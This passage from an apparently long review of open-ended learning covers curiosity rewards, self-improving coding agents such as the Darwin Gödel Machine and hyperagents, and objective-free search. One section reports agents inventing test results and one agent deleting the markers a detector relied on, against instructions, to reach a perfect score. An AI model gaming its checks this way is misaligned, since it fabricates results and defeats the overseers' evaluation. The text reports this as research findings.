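No form of curiosity is therefore best for all agents. The optimal reward depends on how the agent learns and on the range of environments it faces. For example, an agent with a better memory might need less of a novelty bonus. Consistent with this, Keller and colleagues found that none of 24 intrinsic rewards was best in every setting.

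In the building with four rooms, the framework can't be used to judge a reward until somebody specifies what the agent is there to achieve. If the machine in room D gives food to any agent that can operate it, a reward that keeps the agent at the levers in room C would raise its fitness. If the puzzle is also in a different room in every building, the reward can't simply be tied to room C, and learning progress might be the best reward available. If the machine never provides anything the agent needs, the hours at the levers are wasted, however much the agent learns.

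For a machine, the designer still chooses the fitness function and the environments. The designer has to specify the result, but can use a search to find what the agent should find rewarding. This search takes a lot of computation. The box experiment has a world of only 36 squares, yet comparing its 54,000 reward functions at 200 lifetimes each takes almost 11 million lifetimes.

### Information that improves nothing

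Singh's framework ranks reward functions, but it doesn't show whether an environment lets an agent keep improving. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) propose a test for this in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They object to definitions based on novelty and learnability, such as the one from Hughes and colleagues, because an agent can keep producing new and learnable things without getting better at anything.

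They work with bandit problems, which take their name from slot machines. The agent chooses repeatedly from the same set of actions, and each action has an average reward that it must discover. Let θ stand for everything unknown about the environment. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to earn it:

B(ρ) = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

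Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the environment and the action, which measures how closely the choice depends on the facts. (Strictly, B is the greatest lower bound, because there may be no exact minimum.)

Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and either is equally likely to be the good one. An agent can average 0.5 by guessing, which requires no information, so B(0.5) = 0. To get 1 every time, it must know which lever is good, which takes 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, the unit Zhu and Van Roy use. To average 0.75, it only has to be right three times out of four, and B(0.75) is about 0.13 nats.

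Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow at least in proportion to time. The average over 2,000 steps would then be at least about twice the average over the first 1,000. To achieve this, the agent must keep reaching levels of performance that require more knowledge.

An environment with only eight actions fails this test. Suppose there are eight levers, and each always gives its own fixed reward, a number between 0 and 1 that can have infinitely many decimal places. A single pull reveals one reward exactly, which is an infinite amount of information. But the agent can use this information only to choose a lever, and specifying one of eight levers takes at most log 8 nats, about 2.08. The bit-equivalent can't exceed this, however long the agent observes. The cap would be the same if each pull also revealed a new fact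 about history.

Infinitely many levers don't help if their payments are unrelated. After T pulls the agent has tried at most T levers, and Zhu and Van Roy prove that its average bit-equivalent is at most log T, which is less than 14 nats after a million pulls.

They then construct an environment that passes, the insatiable linear bandit. It can be pictured as an endless row of switches, where each action turns on any finite number of them. Each switch adds a fixed amount to the reward, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on. There are always more good switches to find, and each one increases the reward the agent can get.

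Standard methods fail in this environment. Thompson sampling draws a possible version of the environment from the agent's beliefs and takes the action that would be best in it. In any draw, about one in six of the untested switches looks worthwhile by chance, so the method would turn on an unlimited number of them, and most would reduce the reward. An agent that considers only the first M switches avoids this, but its bit-equivalent can't exceed M log 2. Zhu and Van Roy solve this by having the agent start with a few switches and gradually consider more. They prove that the bit-equivalent grows linearly under a suitable schedule, and that no agent can exceed linear growth.

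Unlike novelty and learnability, the bit-equivalent separates useful information from the rest. But it measures how much knowledge an improvement requires, not how large the improvement is. In a variant of the switch problem, every reward is either 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 can only rise gradually towards certainty. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this version is also open-ended, even though the later gains must become too small to matter.

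The test also concerns behaviour over infinite time. An agent that writes programs of up to a gigabyte has a finite number of actions, so by this definition its environment is not open-ended. The cap is about 5.5 billion nats, which the agent may never reach in practice. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that their definition covers only bandits. In a bandit, no action changes what the agent can do next, so the agent can't build a tool and then use it.

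### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use an outside score to judge a system whose main activity is building tools. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

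It starts with one coding agent, a short program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The language model itself never changes. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers have a better chance, as do agents with few offspring, and every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the record of its own attempts at a benchmark, a standard set of programming tasks, and proposes one new feature for itself.
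3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature.
4. The system tests the new agent on the benchmark, starting with ten tasks and adding more if it can do the basics.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The archive comes from the tradition of Lehman and Stanley, but the system has no novelty score. Benchmark scores determine which agents are likely to have offspring.

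Zhang and colleagues used the benchmarks SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, the best agent could view files by line and replace single passages instead of whole files. It also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them. The table compares its score with those of three reduced versions of the system.

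| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement: the starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The Polyglot figures come from a sample of 50 tasks. On the entire benchmark, the full system raised its agent's score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

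The version without an archive is a weak comparison, because after one bad change it has to build on the damaged agent. The greedy version is a better test of whether low scorers are worth keeping, and it finished 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 behind on Polyglot. This may be because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a greedy search would not have built on either of them. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3, but they give only one score per benchmark for each reduced version.

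An agent with a low score can therefore still belong to a promising lineage. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this by guiding its search with a measure of whole clades, or branches of the family tree.

The evidence that the improvements generalise is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the starting agent with the same model. It also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although it had evolved without access to that benchmark. By contrast, the best Polyglot agent beat the starting agent on Polyglot by only just over one percentage point when run with either of two other language models.

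### Beyond programming

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that modifying an agent is a programming task, so getting better at programming can also make an agent better at modifying itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at changing its own code. The system also depends on a procedure for deciding what to improve next that its designers wrote and that it can't change.

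*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that modifies agents and can also rewrite itself. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the score-weighted choice of parents, and ran the system on two tasks at once. The tasks were to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median scores over five runs, on test tasks the agents had not seen.

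| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, modifying part fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 overstates the improvement in judgement. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from learning that format. The results also varied widely between runs, with a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 0.56 for paper decisions without an archive. The full system did significantly better than both reduced versions, but its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not significant.

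The robot task was to make a robot raise its body as high as possible. A reward that directly measured height scored 0.348, slightly less than the rewards that hyperagents wrote. Robots can easily get stuck at standing tall, but the hyperagents' rewards almost always made the robot jump. As with Singh's optimal rewards, a limited learner did better with a reward that was not a direct copy of the goal.

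Zhang and colleagues then moved hyperagents from these tasks to a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds with the modifying part held fixed, the score had risen by 0.63. Moving only the modifying part produced a gain of 0.62, and moving only the part that does the task produced 0.10. The hyperagents mainly carried over skill at making improvements, although part of the gain again came from learning the answer format. In a longer trial of 200 rounds, in which the modifying part could keep changing, experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61. The difference was not significant, so earlier experience may matter little over a long run.

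One hyperagent wrote itself a tool that subtracts its average score over an earlier window from its average over a recent one. This is essentially the formula for learning progress, applied to an outside score. The language model's training data presumably included moving averages, so the hyperagent did not discover the idea from scratch. But the tool fits the view that a measure of learning is a means for an agent to reach a result.

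### When the score is gamed or outgrown

The main objection to outside scores is that an agent may raise its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Zhang and Clune had raised this objection in OMNI, and the Darwin Gödel Machine provided an example. The language model sometimes wrote out results for software tests it had never run, so they asked the system to fix this and scored each agent with a program that detected invented results. One agent reached 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Another still invented results but got a perfect score after only two modifications, because it removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone.

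Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. They also keep every version of every agent so that people can trace and review each change. They treat benchmark gains as necessary but not sufficient evidence of progress. For the main experiments, they argue that an agent exploiting quirks of one benchmark would not also have improved on the other. This argument is good for the agent evolved on SWE-bench, which doubled the starting score on Polyglot, but weaker for the agent evolved on Polyglot, which raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent.

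The hyperagents could not see their test tasks either. Zhang and colleagues note that this keeps the test answers from leaking but doesn't stop agents from gaming the scores used in training. Agents can game a benchmark score because it always stands for some further result, which they may fail to achieve even when they score well. An animal can't cheat at fitness in this way, because leaving descendants doesn't stand for any further result.

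A benchmark also stops providing guidance once an agent solves every task in it, and the agent may have stopped improving in useful ways long before. In *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue more broadly that most self-improving agents depend on fixed, human-designed loops that fail to keep up as the agents become more capable. They want agents to assess their own abilities, decide what to learn and evaluate how well they are learning.

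Zhang and colleagues accept that a fixed set of tasks limits both of their systems, and suggest generating new tasks as the agents improve. This would let the agents keep improving for longer, but somebody would still have to decide which new tasks are worth solving. Letting agents change their own evaluation is riskier, since the agent that removed the markers had in effect changed its own evaluation. In the main hyperagent experiments, agents could therefore rewrite how they improve themselves but not how the system scored them or chose parents. Zhang and colleagues have preliminary results from letting agents improve the choice of parents.

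## Do curiosity rewards keep agents on things they can learn?

Agents can collect a curiosity reward without learning anything, just as they can game an external score. Schmidhuber, Oudeyer and others argue that a well-designed curiosity reward leads the agent to whatever it can learn next, because the reward disappears wherever the agent stops learning. Critics, including Zhang and colleagues in OMNI, reply that training strengthens any behaviour that keeps the reward high, and that learning is only one way to keep it high.

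Both sides accept that rewarding total prediction error leads to the noisy-TV problem, but they disagree about whether a better reward formula solves it or only makes the agent's distractions harder to spot.

### Curiosity alone in video games

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran the first large test of deep reinforcement learning on curiosity alone. Their 54 environments included 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros. and some simulated robots. The reward was the agent's error in predicting the result of its own action:

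r_int = ‖φ(o′) − f(o, a)‖²

Here o is the current image, a is the action, o′ is the next image, and φ is a neural network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers. The world model f predicts those numbers. Predicting pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Most experiments used one of two versions of φ. One had random settings that never changed. The other learned to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it, so it tended to keep the parts of the image that the agent could affect.

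The researchers recorded the game scores but never used them in training. They also hid the end of each game from the agents, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for instance, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is a point for every moment it stays alive.

The curious agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games with the learned version of φ, and in 70 per cent with the random version. Curiosity can lead to points in a game like Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores by breaking them. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes less familiar and harder to predict. When the player runs out of lives, the full wall comes back, which the agent has seen many times, so a curious agent has a reason to keep the ball in play.

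Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens often because game designers build games to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the scores reflect the designers' skill as well as the agents' curiosity, and a world that nobody designed might not reward exploration as reliably. Random play is also a weak baseline, and the curious agents did not beat it in Atlantis or Ice Hockey.

None of the games seemed to produce the noisy-TV problem, so the researchers built a maze that would. It had nine rooms, and the agent earned a point for reaching the one furthest from where it started. An agent with only this reward never got there, while one that also had a curiosity bonus usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the agents sometimes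 still learned to reach the goal.

The learned φ did not prevent this. It tends to leave out whatever the agent can't affect, but the agent could affect the television. The maze also had a task reward to draw the agent away from the screen, which an agent trained only on a curiosity reward would not have.

### Random network distillation

Two months later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), proposed a different prediction problem. The right answer to it depends only on the current observation, so randomness and missing information no longer cause errors:

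1. A target network with random, fixed settings turns each observation o into a list of numbers, g(o).
2. A predictor network sees the same observation and learns to produce the same numbers. It trains on what the agent has observed so far.
3. The reward is the predictor's error, ‖ĝ(o) − g(o)‖².

The target's numbers are meaningless, but they give the predictor something to learn. The predictor's error is low for observations like those it has trained on and high for unfamiliar ones, so the method in effect counts visits, and it works with images.

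Suppose a button makes a screen show heads or tails at random. A world model can never reliably predict the next image, so an agent rewarded for the model's errors can keep pressing the button. Random network distillation avoids this problem because it doesn't involve forecasting the next image, and neither image earns a reward once the predictor has trained on both. The static in room B is harder to handle because every frame is new to the agent. The reward there falls only as far as the predictor generalises from one frame of static to another, so the method can still fail when a source of noise keeps producing new images.

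The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The table shows average final scores for agents that received the game's own reward, with and without a bonus.

| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | −3 |
| Error in predicting the next observation | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 0 |
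| None | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Average human player | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a bonus for prediction error did worse than one without it, and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The simulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a common precaution against memorising a sequence of moves, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether one more step would take it through. The doorway acted as an unintended noisy TV, which is better evidence than the maze that the problem can arise in ordinary settings.

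Even without the game's reward, agents using random network distillation regularly found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. But they planned poorly over long periods. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors, but it rarely did because opening a nearer door brought an immediate reward.

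Once agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often turned to dangerous objects, such as a moving skull that they jumped over again and again. Burda and colleagues suspect that these interactions stayed rare in the agents' experience because they are hard to achieve. A reward for rarity can apparently keep an agent repeating an activity whether or not it is still learning much.

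### Rewarding improvement in noisy surroundings

One way to deal with noise is to estimate it and subtract it from the reward. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe an agent, AMA, whose model predicts both the next observation and how much that observation is likely to vary. The reward is the prediction error minus a multiple of the expected variation. In a small grid world, they gave agents an action that filled about half of their view with random numbers. With this action available, an agent rewarded only for prediction error visited far fewer states, while AMA was almost unaffected. Noise can still earn AMA a reward until it has learned how noisy each situation is.

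Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward improvement instead, citing the evidence from Ten and colleagues that people monitor their own progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), works as follows:

1. A world model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The program records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. At regular intervals, the world model trains on the experience collected so far.
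3. An error model learns to predict how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update, given the observation and the action.
4. The reward is the difference between this expected earlier error and the present one:

r_int = E[log error before the update] − log error now

If the expected earlier error is 0.8 and the present one is 0.5, the reward is about ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47. The average reward for pure noise is still about zero. A fall from 0.08 to 0.05 gives the same reward as a fall from 0.8 to 0.5, because the logarithm depends only on the ratio of the two errors. An agent might therefore spend time refining predictions that are already good enough for any practical purpose.

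A simpler method is to keep a copy of the old world model and compare its error with the new one's. Hou and colleagues prove that this difference can be negative even when the agent has gained information. If the reward instead uses the expected earlier error, it is always at least a fixed fraction of the information gain. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed noise of constant size. It gives only a lower limit on the reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the most informative action earns the highest reward.

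The first test used images of handwritten digits. One starting image always led to the same picture, and another led to a digit chosen at random. LPM's reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's took about 400 steps and was temporarily higher for the random one. EDT, which rewards observations far from earlier ones, kept giving the random one a higher reward.

The next test was a three-room maze with 2,176 positions. One version had a wall of random pixels, and another replaced the agent's view with a random photograph whenever it stood idle. Over ten runs, LPM visited an average of 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, the most of any method in both cases. In the version without noise, EDT was slightly ahead. Averaged over all three versions, LPM led the next-best method by 7.6 per cent.

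In a third test, the agent drove a car in a simple physics simulation. The noisy version had an extra control that froze the car and returned random readings. The table shows the percentage of 100 combinations of position and speed that each method reached, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
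| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| EME, a learned distance between successive states | 89.2 | 32.5 | 63.6% |
| Prediction error in features the agent can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

LPM's exploration fell the least when noise was added, but four of the six other methods explored more without noise. Its lead in the noisy version is also uncertain, since its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points. AMA did poorly here despite succeeding in the grid world, so a method that resists noise in one environment may not resist it in another.

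Hou and colleagues also ran three Atari games with and without the random photographs. LPM had the highest score in four of the six cases, and the photographs changed its scores by less than 5 per cent. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score well within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took at least twice as long.

These experiments support the claim that rewarding improvement protects an agent from noise, but they don't show whether it also leads the agent to the most useful things to learn. The researchers added all the noise themselves, as random images or readings unrelated to anything else. None of the tests included anything like the machine in room D, which resembles noise until the agent has learned something elsewhere. An agent that quickly ignores noise might ignore the machine just as quickly.

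### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem and receives a reward for the correct ones. It can settle early on a few ways of answering and stop trying others. To counter this, Runpeng Dai, Linfeng Song and colleagues introduced Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE) in 2025. CDE adds a bonus for uncertainty.

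Part of the bonus is the perplexity of the model's own answer:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token) )

where the sum runs over the answer's n tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If it gave every token 1/4, the perplexity is 4, so less expected answers earn more. The other part comes from several estimators that predict the reward an answer will receive. The more they disagree, the larger the bonus. Dai, Song and colleagues reported a gain of about three points on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. The model was still earning a reward for correct answers, so the result shows that the bonus can help with a task, not that it would lead anywhere useful without one.

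Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues also introduced in 2025, has a language model write its own training problems. The problems concern short programs. The model might see a program and an input and have to work out the output, or see some inputs and outputs and have to write the program. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The same model acts as proposer and solver. If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer earns

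r = 1 − s, if s is between 0 and 1

and nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. With eight attempts, a problem solved four times earns 0.5 and a problem solved once earns 0.875. The reward therefore excludes problems that are trivial or hopeless at the moment, and favours the hardest of the rest.

Zhao and colleagues reported that the resulting models did better overall on coding and mathematics benchmarks than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. But a moderate success rate doesn't prove that the solver can learn from a problem. A solver asked to guess a coin toss would always succeed about half the time, and the proposer would keep receiving a reward of about 0.5. Absolute Zero guards against this by rejecting programs that give different outputs when run again. This check can't catch a program whose output is fixed but too scrambled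 for the solver to work out, so that the solver succeeds only through occasional lucky guesses. Measuring whether the solver's success rate is rising would catch such a program but would require more computation.

### Five conditions for a curious language model

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that bonuses like CDE's should not be called curiosity. Perplexity is a property of the model's output, and the model can raise it by choosing less likely words without learning anything about the world. In this respect it resembles a television that the agent can control with a remote. The objection applies less to the disagreement among CDE's estimators, because they predict how an outside check will score the answer. Absolute Zero is closer still to what Amayuelas and colleagues want, because its solver often has to predict what a program will do.

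They set four conditions for any curious agent and add a fifth for one that is also open-ended. Their tests for the first four don't require looking inside the agent.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| It predicts how its environment will respond | Researchers compare its prediction before an action with what then happens |
| Its predictions improve through the present interaction | After a set of observations, its error on new cases falls more than that of a control agent that did not receive them |
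| It acts in order to learn | Among actions of similar value for the task, it prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when researchers remove the intrinsic reward |
| It keeps what it has learned | Its predictions stay accurate when researchers clear its context window, but not when they also erase its stored memory |
| It chooses what to investigate | None |

The last condition matters most for agents without a task, and it is the only one without a test. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, even systems that carry out long research projects, such as AlphaEvolve, fail it because people define the problem. Agents that store notes or skills also fail it if they choose their actions for the task reward rather than for what they expect to learn.

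This dispute is partly about what a word means. Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, accept that varied output can make a search more robust, and they offer no experiment in which an agent that meets their conditions does better than one that doesn't. They do describe a system that meets the first four conditions, WorldLLM, which keeps a set of hypotheses in English about how its environment responds and revises them as it acts. A reward for prediction error worked best in WorldLLM, and a reward for learning progress did worse because the progress was hard to estimate. Although learning progress is the better reward in theory, prediction error may therefore work better in practice, at least where there is little noise.

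### Learning within the context window

A language model's weights don't change while it is in use, but its predictions often improve as its context window fills with observations. This is called in-context learning, and some researchers regard it as a form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues grant that in-context learning could satisfy their first two conditions, but they argue that it does not by itself make the agent choose informative actions, and that the improvement disappears once the observations leave the window.

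Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested whether it can at least supply the reward. This would be much cheaper than retraining a world model to measure progress. They first trained a sequence model to predict what happens in many environments of one type, using random actions. They then froze it and trained a separate policy to collect observations, using one of three rewards:

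- Surprise is the improbability of each observation according to the model.
- The description-length reward is the amount by which an observation would become easier to predict if the model could add that observation to its evidence.
- The future-prediction reward is the amount by which an observation improves the model's predictions of everything that follows. The program computes it by hiding the observation and measuring how much worse the predictions become. If an observation raises the probability given to one later event from 1/4 to 1/2, it earns one bit for that event.

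Their first result is that in environments where chance plays a part and each state affects the next, no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions always equals the true information gain. For example, someone who knows a railway line perfectly can still predict the next station better after seeing the name of the current one. They have learned nothing new about the line, but the future-prediction reward still goes up.

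The problem disappears if the result of each action depends only on the action and on fixed hidden rules, as in an experiment where every trial starts afresh. In that case, the future-prediction reward is on average at most the information gain, and the description-length reward is on average at least the information gain. Both approach the information gain over long sequences.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three settings of this kind:

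- The policy measured an unknown mathematical function at points on a square, where some tiles of a checkerboard gave noisy readings.
- In the code-breaking game Mastermind, it guessed a hidden row of colours. A noisy version had one bad colour, and the program replaced any peg of that colour with a random one before giving feedback.
- In Alchemy, it applied potions to stones to discover the rules of transformation. A noisy version had one type of stone that changed at random.

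Without noise, the surprise reward worked as well in Mastermind as training directly on the final test, and it also did well in Alchemy. With noise, it did worse than choosing at random in all three settings. In the function experiment, the policy's surprise reward rose during training while its test results fell. The other two rewards performed well in every noisy setting, and in the function experiment they matched training directly on the test.

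In-context learning can therefore distinguish useful observations from noise, at least under favourable conditions. The sequence models had been trained on the same types of environment and noise, and in the function experiment the noisy tiles were always in the same places. The models were also built for this purpose, whereas Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated. Their method computes the reward only at the end of an episode, and it would be hard to use over an agent's whole life because the context window is limited.

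### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive experiment would offer an agent hundreds of activities of four kinds: some it can learn right away, some it can learn only after mastering another, some that are pure noise, and some that produce noise when the agent presses a button. Researchers would invent the rules so that a language model could not know them from training, and would use kinds of noise that no part of the agent had been exposed to.

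The researchers would train copies of one agent, each with a different reward: prediction error, random network distillation, learning progress or an in-context estimate of information gain. Every copy would get the same amount of computation. One control would choose activities at random, and another would train directly on the final test. At intervals, they would clear each agent's context window, leave its stored memory intact, and test its predictions on all the learnable activities. They would repeat the experiment with noise making up 50, 90 and 99 per cent of the activities, and continue each run long after the agents had mastered the easy ones.

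If the supporters of curiosity rewards are right, the agents rewarded for learning should continue to do much better than random choice as the proportion of noise grows, and should return to the dependent activities once these become learnable. If the critics are right, the agents' rewards should stay high while their test results stop improving. The agents might also avoid the noise but never return to the dependent activities, which would mean that curiosity rewards keep agents on things they can already learn but don't lead them to things that become learnable later.

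## Does searching without an objective get further than pursuing one?

An agent can avoid noise and keep learning without ever reaching anything people wanted. Lehman and Stanley claim that if a goal is hard enough, a search that ignores it is still more likely to reach it than a search that pursues it. To test this, researchers have to fix a goal g and a number of trials. Let p_free(g) be the chance that a search with no information about g reaches it in that many trials. Let p_aim(g) be the chance for a search that favours whatever comes closer to g. The claim is that, for hard goals,

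p_free(g) > p_aim(g)

A much weaker claim is that a search for g does better if it also explores. Few researchers would deny this, but evidence for it can easily be mistaken for evidence that having a goal hurts the search. If a search keeps a score for g and adds a reward for variety, its success supports only the weaker claim. A search without a goal might also find something else just as good as g. This possibility makes the stronger claim more plausible but harder to test, because somebody has to judge what is just as good.

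Novelty search succeeded in the hard maze, but Lehman and Stanley had designed that maze to mislead a goal-directed search. Later experiments used goals that nobody had designed to be misleading.

### Breeding the same picture twice

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six greyscale pictures from Picbreeder as targets. They ran the website's own software, with the same settings wherever possible, but replaced the visitors with a program that selected pictures for their resemblance to the target. The same algorithm had already produced all six pictures, so they were known to be images it could produce.

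The program failed to reach the more complex pictures, and it reached the simpler ones only with much larger neural networks than the visitors had bred. Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target. One of Picbreeder's best-known pictures, a skull, took 74 generations to evolve, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept these pictures because they liked them, whereas a program that selects for resemblance to a skull would be unlikely to keep a dish.

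The comparison favours searching without a target, though, because all the targets were pictures that such a search had already found. Suppose there are a million equally accessible pictures and each run of Picbreeder finds 1,000 of them. A picture named in advance then has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning up in a run. If a program aiming at one picture finds it 5 per cent of the time, aiming is 50 times as likely to succeed. But if researchers take all their targets from one run of Picbreeder, that run has found 100 per cent of them and the program will find only 5 per cent.

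The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a new crowd of visitors would breed the skull again, and Woolley and Stanley don't claim that one would. They conclude that an algorithm's failure to reach a preset target is weak evidence about whether it can discover impressive things, and their results support that well.

Later work reached such pictures by aiming at them. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) tried the same challenge with quality-diversity search, which keeps a good example of each kind of candidate. They report that it far outperformed objective-based search at matching pictures bred by people. Since the search still aimed to match a given picture, this result supports exploring while pursuing a goal rather than abandoning the goal.

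Earle and colleagues note that gradient descent also works well if the network's layout is fixed beforehand. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error, then adjusts all the connections to reduce it. Few methods pursue a target more directly, so the failure in 2011 can't be due to the target alone. But gradient descent had the correct colour of every pixel to work from, and nobody has such a complete copy of the answer to an unsolved problem.

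### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of the networks to test whether the way a search reaches a picture affects what the search can do next.

A Picbreeder network draws its picture one pixel at a time. It takes the pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Every neuron also has a value at each pixel, so researchers can display those values as a picture and see how the network builds the final image. For example, a neuron that computes exp(−x²) has the same value at x and −x, so anything built only on that neuron has matching left and right halves.

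Kumar and colleagues rearranged the bred skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a copy random connection strengths and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Training failed on the irregular layout that evolution had produced. The two skulls look the same, but the networks differ. In the bred network, symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to the shape of the skull, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves don't match in any of the 12 layers before the final output.

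The researchers also varied one connection at a time. In the bred network, one connection controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every change distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues picked examples that showed both networks at their best, and published the complete set. They found the same contrast in two other pictures, and also when they changed many connections at once in random directions, which they tried in case single connections were the wrong thing to examine.

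If bred networks have reusable parts, they should be better starting points for new pictures. A search without an objective might then get further in the long run, even where both methods can reach the same picture. Such parts seem to be common in Picbreeder. Kumar and colleagues cite *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017), which found networks with separate controls for features such as an apple's size and the angle of its stem. A more direct test would start from both skulls and compare how much work it takes to turn each into a different face.

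Kumar and colleagues say they are not arguing that Picbreeder's search is superior. Their two networks differ in how they were made as well as in whether there was a target. People bred one by evolution, starting from a very small network, while gradient descent trained the other at full size. Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but with a target, and still got bloated networks, which suggests that the target matters. But their experiment also removed the people. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything like a face, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that people favour such regularities partly because they find them beautiful. Human taste might therefore explain the tidy networks just as well as the absence of a target does. Random selection also has no target, and in Earle and colleagues' version of Picbreeder it produced less recognisable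 objects than human selection did.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault as the network trained to draw the skull. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. It seemed to have separate procedures for stationery and animals. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but we can't tell from its correct answers whether it has a single procedure for adding or just separate procedures for more cases. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on many different skulls to see whether it eventually learns that skulls are symmetrical. If it does, more data might fix the problem without any change to the objective.

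### When novelty search gets lost

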